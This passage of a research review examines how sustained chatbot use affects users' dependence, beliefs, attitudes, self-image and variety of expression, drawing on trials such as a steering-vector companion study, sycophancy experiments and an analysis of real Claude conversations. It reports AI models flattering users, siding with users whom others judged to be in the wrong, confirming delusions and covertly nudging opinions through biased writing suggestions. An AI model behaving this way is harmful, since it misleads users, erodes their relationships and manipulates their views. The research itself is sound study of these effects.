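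Milton and colleagues found that scores on such scales can contradict how people describe themselves. Even the 74 people who called themselves dependent scored, on average, on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4.

The researchers conclude that the scales, which come largely from clinical work on addiction, miss what young adults mean by dependence. Participants described turning to AI first for almost everything, handing over schoolwork and decisions, and relying on it to calm down. Some people may also use "dependent" loosely, as they might say they depend on coffee. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the wording of the questions matters a great deal. Average scale scores indicated little dependence, even though a quarter of the sample reported it.

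### When heavy use is a problem

These scales are based on measures of internet, smartphone and gaming problems, whose designers adapted criteria for addiction. Some psychologists object that this approach treats ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. According to Suh and colleagues, Kardefelt-Winther warned before ChatGPT existed against treating frequent technology use as a problem when people can still control it and it doesn't affect the rest of their lives. In 2025 Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues raised the same objection to "ChatGPT addiction". They want clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning before anyone calls intensive use a disorder.

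The objection is right about time spent and about some of the questionnaire items. A contented programmer who has found more uses for her assistant could truthfully agree that she spends progressively more time with AI and becomes fully absorbed in it. Agreement with items about losing sleep or hiding one's use from family is harder to explain this way. Two people with the same total score may therefore be in very different situations, so a careful study would also report the items separately.

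Suh and colleagues define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life, which meets the objection. Their version of the ChatGPT scale fits that definition less well. They dropped the items on feeling anxious or irritable without access and on trying and failing to cut down, because the dependence questionnaire in the same survey covered similar ground. Their measure of problematic use therefore lacks the most direct sign of lost control.

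A change can matter without being a disorder. For example, someone who stops asking friends for advice because a chatbot is easier may have lost something they valued. The studies below mostly concern milder changes like this.

### Liking and wanting a friendly AI

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI that acts like a companion, in two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total.

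To control how companionable the AI was, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it passes through the model's layers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations to push the replies in a chosen direction. The team generated thousands of pairs of replies to the same messages, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant. They then used a training procedure to find a vector that made the warm replies more likely when added and less likely when subtracted. They applied it at one middle layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B:

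new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

With λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. With λ = 1 it jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in getting to know the user, and with λ = −1 it is cold and businesslike. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a separate test with 297 people, the AI seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. When simulated users asked the AI to change its style, strongly steered versions hardly changed, while versions that relied on written instructions changed a great deal.

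The vector changed sycophancy as well as friendliness. On standard tests, the model's rate of sycophantic behaviour rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects below may come from the model agreeing with people.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

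The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. The first eight rows are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
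| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Acting on its advice, or wanting to consult it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from people rating the cold versions higher. The rest came from a drop of about 3 points in the friendly versions' ratings over the month.

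The main evidence that wanting grew comes from answers to the question about sadness. Ratings rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and by about 1.2 points a week more at λ = 1 than at λ = −1. Most of the rise came in the final week. In earlier weeks people knew they would talk to the AI again on Monday, but in week four they were about to lose it for good, so the same question had a different meaning. This makes the overall rise weak evidence that attachment built up week by week. The difference between versions is better evidence about the effect of friendliness, because everyone faced the same ending and people with friendlier versions minded it more.

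Kirk and colleagues also tested how people responded to losing access. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

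Some people probably said goodbye only out of politeness. Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions of the AI than to cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version too. About 16 percent of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the other versions.

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23 percent had grown sadder about endings while liking the AI less. Relationship-seeking AI produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used it, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency forming, which is a strong name because they sorted people only by whether each trend went up or down, and the jump in the final week would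 have changed many people's trends to "up".

### More friendliness is not always more appealing

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. An AI that professes too much emotion seems to put people off, whereas addictive drugs usually produce more dependence at higher doses. A developer who compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have underestimated the effect of moderate warmth.

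Moderate warmth is also typical of the models developers have been releasing. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were more relationship-seeking than the last. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28. An AI judge scored the models on single replies, so the match with the trial's settings is approximate, and newer models may be more or less relationship-seeking.

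Talking to a friendly AI for four weeks had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. Compared with cold versions, the confidence intervals were −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 SD for social health, which rules out all but very small average differences. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect faded over the month.

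The subject of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed policy. In a non-randomised comparison, they were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the researchers suspect they missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm.

These results quantify alignment myopia. A developer who collected ratings after a first conversation would have recorded an 11-point advantage for friendly AI, nearly three times the advantage a month later. Those ratings would not have measured users' sadness at losing the AI, their greater demand for AI companions, or their changed views on whether AI is conscious.

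### Voice, text and time

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

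The study measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. It separately measured problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Both were low throughout, and emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week.

For the same amount of daily use, a human-sounding voice was associated with slightly less dependence than text (−0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). Personal conversations were also associated with slightly less dependence than open-ended ones (−0.06), but with slightly more loneliness.

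This comparison holds daily use constant, but people with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. The voice probably caused the extra time, so holding time constant removes part of its effect. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it most. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. The study is therefore weak evidence that giving people a voice chatbot makes them less dependent.

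In the most widely quoted result, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. Researchers assigned the form of the chatbot but not the time people spent with it, so long chats might make people lonely, or people having a lonely month might chat for longer. Few participants were heavy users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the highest was 28.

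Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and so did time with other people. Every participant used the chatbot, so either change could reflect the time of year rather than the chatbot, as Fang and colleagues point out.

### Asking an AI or asking a friend

Agreement may draw people back to an AI as much as warmth does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average.

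In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those with the sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and were less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising (by 0.49 points). Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict, and the effects on rightness and repair were two to three times as large.

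The experiments measured whether people wanted to use the AI again after one conversation. Wanting to return shows that they found it appealing but, despite the paper's title, does not show dependence in the sense of difficulty doing without AI. The appeal still matters for training, because people gave better ratings to the AI that had made them less willing to apologise.

In the experiment with imaginary conflicts, the non-sycophantic AI told people they were in the wrong, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of agreement and criticism. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by adding a neutral AI, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. Its five studies had 3,075 participants in total.

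The first two studies found that people mainly want understanding and reassurance from friends and family rather than AI, but that sycophantic AI gives more of both than neutral AI does. In the third, people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (0.18 SD). They also felt less need to discuss the matter further (0.26 SD).

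The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had no assigned AI. Each week, participants with an AI rated how inclined they were to seek advice from it and from people close to them. They preferred their friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 SD) smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, with no sign that it was still growing after three weeks.

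People with the sycophantic AI also reported less satisfaction with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with others. An analysis of possible causes suggests that the sycophantic AI made the people around them seem less understanding by comparison. The group without AI completed only the opening and closing surveys, and the reported result compares the two kinds of AI, so the sycophantic version may have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one may have raised it.

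Measuring whether people choose an AI or a person tests the worry that AI will displace human relationships more directly than counting minutes does. But Ibrahim and colleagues asked people about their inclinations, and the unchanged social time suggests that their behaviour had not changed. A stronger test would record whom people consulted the next time they had a problem.

In a fifth study, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of AI, without being told which was which, and said which conversation they would like to continue. Most (54.6 percent) chose the sycophantic AI. They were more likely than the other participants to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose an AI's style is therefore unlikely to steer most of them away from sycophancy.

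### One group over fourteen months

All these studies ended within about a month. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) began a longer series of surveys of one group of Americans. In summer 2024 the researchers asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, for five weeks. Another 60 kept using the internet and AI as usual.

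Attachment rose by 33 percentage points more in the first group than in the second, with a wide confidence interval (2 to 64). The figure sounds larger than it is because it averages each person's percentage change, so a move from 1 to 2 on the five-point scale counted as a 100 percent increase. The average participant still disagreed that they felt attached to the AI. A few, though, were strongly attached, including one who wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

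Dependence rose by about 9 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, but neither change was significant. The difference between the groups was −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −11.7 to 10.3, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. At the end, about 15 percent of each group reported at least one symptom of dependence. Attachment thus grew without a matching rise in dependence, at least over five weeks.

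Suh and colleagues surveyed the same people again in August 2025, and 114 of the 149 replied. Their average scores on the questionnaire that runs from 5 to 20 were:

| Date | Average dependence |
|---|---|
| June 2024, before the five weeks | 6.01 |
| August 2024, after the five weeks | 6.33 |
| August 2025 | 6.87 |

The first increase was not statistically significant, but the second increase and the total rise of 0.86 points were. The average stayed close to the bottom of the scale, and scores rose for only 41 percent of people. In the last year, the increases were in the parts of the questionnaire on over-reliance and excessive use. Critics of the addiction label find these symptoms the least convincing, because a person may use AI a lot and still be in control.

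The follow-up also measured problematic use. Only 7 of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. People who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, scored higher on problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties statistically accounted for 60 percent of this link, and frequency of use for 18 percent. Using AI for these purposes was also more strongly correlated with problematic use than frequency was (0.69 versus 0.44).

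But people reported their purposes and their problems in the same survey, so it can't show whether emotional use leads to problems or people with problems turn to AI for comfort. The two measures also overlap, since one item on the problem scale is about using AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, but the result held when the researchers removed that item.

Trials that assigned participants to emotional use of AI had mixed results. In Fang and colleagues' study, personal conversations were associated with slightly less dependence. Chandra and colleagues found no difference. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100 and the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5. So emotional use can make people want more of it, but part of the correlation in the follow-up probably reflects who chooses to use AI that way.

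The rise from 6.01 to 6.87 cannot be attributed to AI use alone. Everyone in the sample was free to use AI throughout, so we don't know how the same people would have answered after a year of using it less. Much else changed in that time. AI products improved and spread, so some people may have agreed that they relied on AI because their jobs now required it. Public discussion of AI dependence may have made people more likely to recognise it in themselves, or to use the word. Twenty-five people reported a mental-health condition they had not reported in 2024, while two no longer reported one. The 35 people who did not reply were younger and more impulsive than those who did, so the remaining sample may not represent the original group.

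Comparing people randomly assigned to different amounts or kinds of AI use is more useful than comparing users with people who have never used AI, because nobody can depend on something they don't use. The original experiment had randomly assigned groups, and a year later they scored 7.06 and 6.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance. By then, everyone had spent a year using AI as they liked after five weeks of assigned conversations.

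## Measuring changes in beliefs, values and ways of expression

People who use AI for months may come to believe or want different things, even if their skills stay the same and they could stop using it at any time. Researchers study four outcomes that need different tests.

| Outcome | Example | How to test it | What can look like change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | Whether the moon landings were faked | Confidence in statements with known answers | Repeating what the AI has just said |
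| Attitudes | Whether the death penalty should be legal | Agreement scales, plus a real choice such as signing a petition | Arguments that are still fresh in memory |
| Values and self-image | Whether loyalty matters more than honesty; whether one is outgoing | Choices across several situations; personality questionnaires | A good mood, or a wish to look good |
| Variety in a population | How much 200 people's essays differ | Comparing unaided work across whole groups | The AI's own wording in assisted work |

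### Lasting change and momentary agreement

For the first three outcomes, a full test follows the same plan as the AI-removal test for skills. Researchers measure everyone's belief, attitude or self-image before the exposure (B₀), straight after it (B₁) and again weeks later, without the AI (B₂). The comparison group might talk to the same AI about something unrelated.

immediate effect = (B₁ − B₀) with the AI − (B₁ − B₀) in the comparison group

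lasting effect = (B₂ − B₀) with the AI − (B₂ − B₀) in the comparison group

Suppose two groups start at 3.0 on a five-point attitude scale. The AI group rises to 3.6 and then falls back to 3.2, while the comparison group rises to 3.1 and stays there. The difference between the groups is 0.5 at first and 0.1 later, so four-fifths of the immediate effect was temporary.

Even after a delay, people may falsely report agreement because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, or because they remember their last answer and want to seem consistent. Researchers can reduce both problems by placing the final questions in a survey that seems unrelated, and by adding new questions whose answers should change if the belief has really changed.

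### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that an AI can change factual beliefs for longer than a session, in this case for the better. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not noticeably faded when the researchers surveyed people again after ten days and after two months.

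The difference was still there after two months, so fresh memory of the conversation can't explain it. But the change was partial, and only about a quarter of the people who debated their theory with the AI ended the conversation below the midpoint of the belief scale. Correcting a belief also doesn't necessarily teach a skill. In the month-long news study described earlier, a chatbot corrected people's judgements of the items they discussed but did not teach them to recognise new fakes.

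People seem to discount what an AI says when they think it is politically biased against them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could talk people out of misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had led people to think it was politically biased. Participants answered the same question before and immediately after the conversation, so the experiment did not measure whether the effect lasted.

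### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Researchers can't score some beliefs as right or wrong, such as the belief that AI systems are conscious, because the question is unsettled. Kirk and colleagues ran a month-long trial comparing friendly and cold versions of an AI. At the end, they asked participants whether AI is actually conscious, has emotions, is aware of itself and feels pleasure and pain. On a 100-point scale, people who had used a friendly version scored 4.9 points higher on these questions than people who had used a cold one, and 11.0 points higher on whether AI seems conscious. Most participants still thought that AI was not truly conscious.

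People's views of their own AI shifted more. On a scale from tool to friend, they rated the friendly versions 14.5 points closer to "friend". This difference was present after the first week and then stayed about the same.

In the companion trial, where people had only one session, friendliness made no significant difference to beliefs about whether AI is conscious (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one AI to AI systems as a whole. But people with one session answered a month after it, while the daily users answered at the end of a month of conversations. One session may have caused a shift that faded, and the daily users' shift may have faded later too. Surveying the daily users again a month after their last conversation would have helped to show whether repeated contact or the timing of the survey explains the different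 results.

### Writing assistants that take sides

An AI can also shift attitudes without openly arguing for anything. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a constitutional argument against the death penalty.

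Afterwards, participants rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its side than those who hadn't. According to Science News, the shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. People who disagreed with the assistant were probably the most likely to reject its suggestions, so this self-selection should have made the shift look smaller.

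The suggestions also changed attitudes more than a fixed list of similar arguments did, so the effect can't come only from reading new arguments. The suggestions may have had more effect because people think through a suggestion more carefully when they have to decide whether to put it in their own essay.

The researchers told some participants in advance that the assistant would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says of both warnings in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a general warning does little for someone who thinks each suggestion is fair.

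This result seems to conflict with the economics experiment, where believing that ChatGPT was biased did weaken its influence. In that experiment, ChatGPT was openly trying to change people's minds, which may have made its arguments easier to discount. But the warnings and topics also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar shift among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society. Both teams measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so neither showed that the change lasts. Someone who regularly uses a biased assistant might never take a long enough break for the effect to wear off, but testing this would require repeated sessions over weeks.

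Both teams were right to use a separate survey, because an essay written with AI help is a poor record of what its writer thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how this help can change how readers perceive both a writer and the writer's opinions. A person may seem to have changed their mind when AI has only changed their text.

### A small bias that grows

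Researchers built the bias into the writing assistants. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed how an AI can also pick up a slight bias from people, exaggerate it and pass it on to other people.

Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

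The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with 3 percent switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percent. When they trained it on random answers, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer produces the fewest errors when there is no pattern to learn.

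Next, a new set of 50 people practised alone and showed almost no bias on average. They then judged 300 more groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. The researchers focused mainly on the first answer, because people gave it before seeing the AI's answer for those faces. "More sad" rose from 51 percent of first answers in the opening block to 61 percent in the last, which showed that people had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

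To compare this with human influence, the researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. These people saw the original participants' answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 55 percent of the time. The next group saw these answers and did not become more biased. In two other versions, the researchers misled participants about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

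| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | No significant change | No significant change |

The label mattered partly because people deferred more to something they thought was an AI. They changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI and 11 percent of disagreements with a person, but in 32 percent when the person's answers were labeled as an AI's.

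In the experiment, the AI's answers were 15 percentage points away from balance and the human answers only 5, so participants with a human partner had less bias to learn. The experiment therefore does not show that people would always learn less bias from one another than from an AI. A fairer comparison would use AI and human partners whose answers were equally biased.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they ran it only once and used different people at each stage. They did not retrain the network on the judgements of the people it had influenced, or retest those people later. They say further research is needed on whether the effect lasts.

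People learned from accurate AI too. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that always gave the right answer reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made their estimates about 2 points more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally on the researchers' measures, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A study that only asked users how much an AI had affected them would therefore underestimate the influence of the biased one.

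In a third experiment, researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, for photos of a financial manager, and 85 percent of the images showed white men. Participants then looked at sets of these images for a second and a half each. They picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager 32 percent of the time before seeing the images and 38 percent afterwards. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, choices did not change significantly. Participants knew what the images were meant to show, so some may have treated them as a hint about the expected answer.

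To find out whether people keep a bias they picked up from an AI, researchers have to test them without it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI and then made the same kind of errors without it. In contrast, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* compares people's choices of personality traits for men and women only before and during AI help. Descriptions written by GPT-3.5 strengthened or reversed gender stereotypes in people's choices, depending on which way the researchers had slanted the text. The reversal suggests that AI could also be used to reduce stereotyping, but people may just have gone along with the descriptions in front of them.

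### Self-image and values

Talking to a chatbot may also affect how people see themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, randomly assigned people to discuss either personal or non-personal topics with GPT-4o. People filled in a personality questionnaire before and after the conversation, and the chatbot filled one in too. After personal conversations, people's answers were closer to the chatbot's. The shift was larger among those who had talked for longer, and those whose answers shifted more had enjoyed the conversation more.

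The participants also became more like one another. This follows if everyone moves towards the same point:

new score = old score + α × (chatbot's score − old score)

α is the fraction of the distance to the chatbot's score that a person moves. If α is 0.1, people who rated their extraversion at 2 and 4 out of 5 and talked to a chatbot with a score of 4 would end at 2.2 and 4.0. The gap between them would shrink by 10 percent, from 2.0 to 1.8. Random variation in how people answer a questionnaire wouldn't normally narrow the gap like this.

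The experiment leaves another explanation open, because everyone talked to a chatbot with the same default personality. If GPT-4o scores as friendly, organised and calm, people who felt good after a pleasant talk about themselves would move closer to its scores even if its personality had not influenced them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to chatbots with opposite traits. If a chatbot's personality does influence people, an outgoing chatbot and a reserved one should shift their scores in different directions.

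This study measured self-image before and after one conversation, although Denton and colleagues cite it as evidence about sustained engagement with AI. Li and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people's self-images became more similar after a single conversation with another person, so the effect may be an ordinary and temporary part of conversation. It would matter more if millions of people regularly talked to the same model and the effect built up, but one session can't show whether it does.

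Values are harder to test than self-image. Sharma and colleagues define them as guiding principles that shape a person's judgements across many situations, as opposed to preferences that apply only in specific cases. A changed answer to one dilemma is therefore weak evidence that a value has changed. A better test would present several unfamiliar dilemmas that set the same two values against each other, such as honesty and loyalty, then repeat this with new dilemmas months later. None of the experiments in this section did this, so the evidence on values is much weaker than the evidence on attitudes. Even a clear result would not show whether the change in a value was harmful.

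### Searching real conversations for signs of change

Experiments use topics and chatbots that researchers choose, so they can't show how often such influence occurs in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues searched for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations, all from one week in December 2025. A small language model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest for their potential to distort a user's value judgements, actions or beliefs about reality. For example, a conversation in which the AI confirms a user's delusion has severe potential to distort beliefs.

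The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written for them.

| What the AI might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
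| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

In a sample of this size, 0.048 percent is about 720 conversations and 0.018 percent is about 270. The rates were much higher for some topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 percent of those about health and wellness. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. A low average across all conversations is therefore weak evidence about people who mainly ask an AI about their relationships.

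Sharma and colleagues use the word "potential" because a transcript can't show that a person changed. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are spying on him and the AI agrees. He may have been sure of it for years, or he may be testing the chatbot. Even if he becomes more certain during the conversation, he may doubt it the next morning. The transcript shows that the AI agreed with him, but there is no independent measurement of his beliefs before or after the conversation, and no comparison group. For privacy reasons, the team also analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person returned with stronger beliefs.

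Signs of regret or action are better evidence, but most people who regret following an AI's advice won't return to tell it. The researchers therefore think their figures are probably too low. But a few false alarms can greatly inflate such low rates. If the rating model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent. In tests, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale, but this is a loose standard because "moderate" and "severe" are only one step apart.

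Transcripts are still useful for deciding what to test. Agreeing with what the user already thought was the most common way the AI might have distorted beliefs, and those beliefs were most often about what was going on in another person's mind. An experiment could ask people how confident they are about a partner's motives before they talk with the AI, immediately afterward and a month later.

### Better stories, fewer plots

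A change can also be visible only when people are studied as a group. Suppose four people each write a story alone and then another with the same AI, and judges rate the stories out of 10.

| Writer | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Shipwreck, 5 | Heist, 7 |
| Ben | Divorce, 6 | Heist, 7 |
| Chloe | Heist, 4 | Heist, 7 |
| Dev | Ghost, 7 | Ghost, 8 |

Every writer improved, and the average rose from 5.5 to 7.25. One simple measure of variety is

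variety = pairs of stories with different plots / all pairs of stories

Four stories make six pairs. At first the two plots differed in all six pairs, so variety was 1. With the AI, they differ only in the three pairs that include Dev's story, so variety fell to 0.5. An editor who wanted four different plots now has only two, although none of the writers did anything wrong.

Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). People who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike. Denton and colleagues cite it alongside other studies with similar findings, including one on brainstorming with ChatGPT.

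How much variety falls depends on the AI. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes research by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of essays depended on how diverse the language model's suggestions were. Convergence can also favour one culture over others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

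These experiments compare work that people did with AI, so they measure assisted performance. The stories may be alike because one model supplied the ideas, without any lasting change in the writers. To find out, researchers would have the same people write alone some weeks later and compare the variety of their work with that of people who had practised without AI. They would also need enough writers, or several separate groups, because each group gives only one measure of variety. Four writers make six pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each writer appears in three of them.

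Speech may be a better place than writing to look for lasting change, because people usually talk without an AI suggesting the next word. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined transcripts of hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common after its release. But some speakers may have been reading scripts written with AI, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues. The rise of these words also doesn't show that vocabulary became less varied overall, since people might have added them without dropping others.

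Experiments show that people can pick up words directly from machines. Li and colleagues describe one by Shen and Wang in which people named pictures aloud with a partner. They tended to adopt the partner's words, and did so more with a machine than with a person.

People who never use AI may change too. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect AI users to pass on new habits to family and friends, such as lower standards for what counts as evidence. If so, a comparison between users and non-users would underestimate AI's effect, because both groups would have changed. Researchers could instead compare whole schools, towns or workplaces that adopted AI at different times.

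## Designing a study that follows people for years

Fan found no sizeable study that linked people's conversations with a general-purpose assistant to the same people's later unaided test results. She proposes a "bridge study" that would connect the usage records that AI companies hold with the skill tests that researchers run. Students who already use an assistant for coursework would agree to share their conversations. Researchers would code each turn by its topic and by which parts of the thinking the student did. They would then test the students without AI on the same topics, immediately and again after a delay, and include new kinds of problems.

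This design would show whether students who hand over more of their work to the assistant later know less, but not whether handing it over is the cause. Fan therefore adds an experiment that randomly varies whether the assistant gives full answers, gives hints, comments on a student's attempt or only evaluates it. She also suggests following students across several courses, because missed learning may accumulate.

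OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the closest existing project, a randomised trial in Estonia run with the University of Tartu and Stanford. The trial covers nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 and lasts several months. It uses both records of students' conversations and repeated cognitive tests. Students take the tests through ChatGPT, so the scores will reflect unassisted capability only if someone makes sure they answer without its help. The results were due in late 2026.

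A longer study, in a school or a workplace, would have six steps:

1. Choose the population.
2. Test everyone without AI.
3. Assign people to different AI use, or find a difference that arose for another reason.
4. Log what people do with AI, with their consent.
5. Test everyone without AI again at intervals.
6. Compare the groups according to a plan published in advance.

### Choosing people and taking a baseline

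Trainees are the natural choice for studying foregone learning, and experienced workers for studying deskilling. Researchers studying both need enough people in each group to analyse the groups separately, since AI could help one and harm the other.

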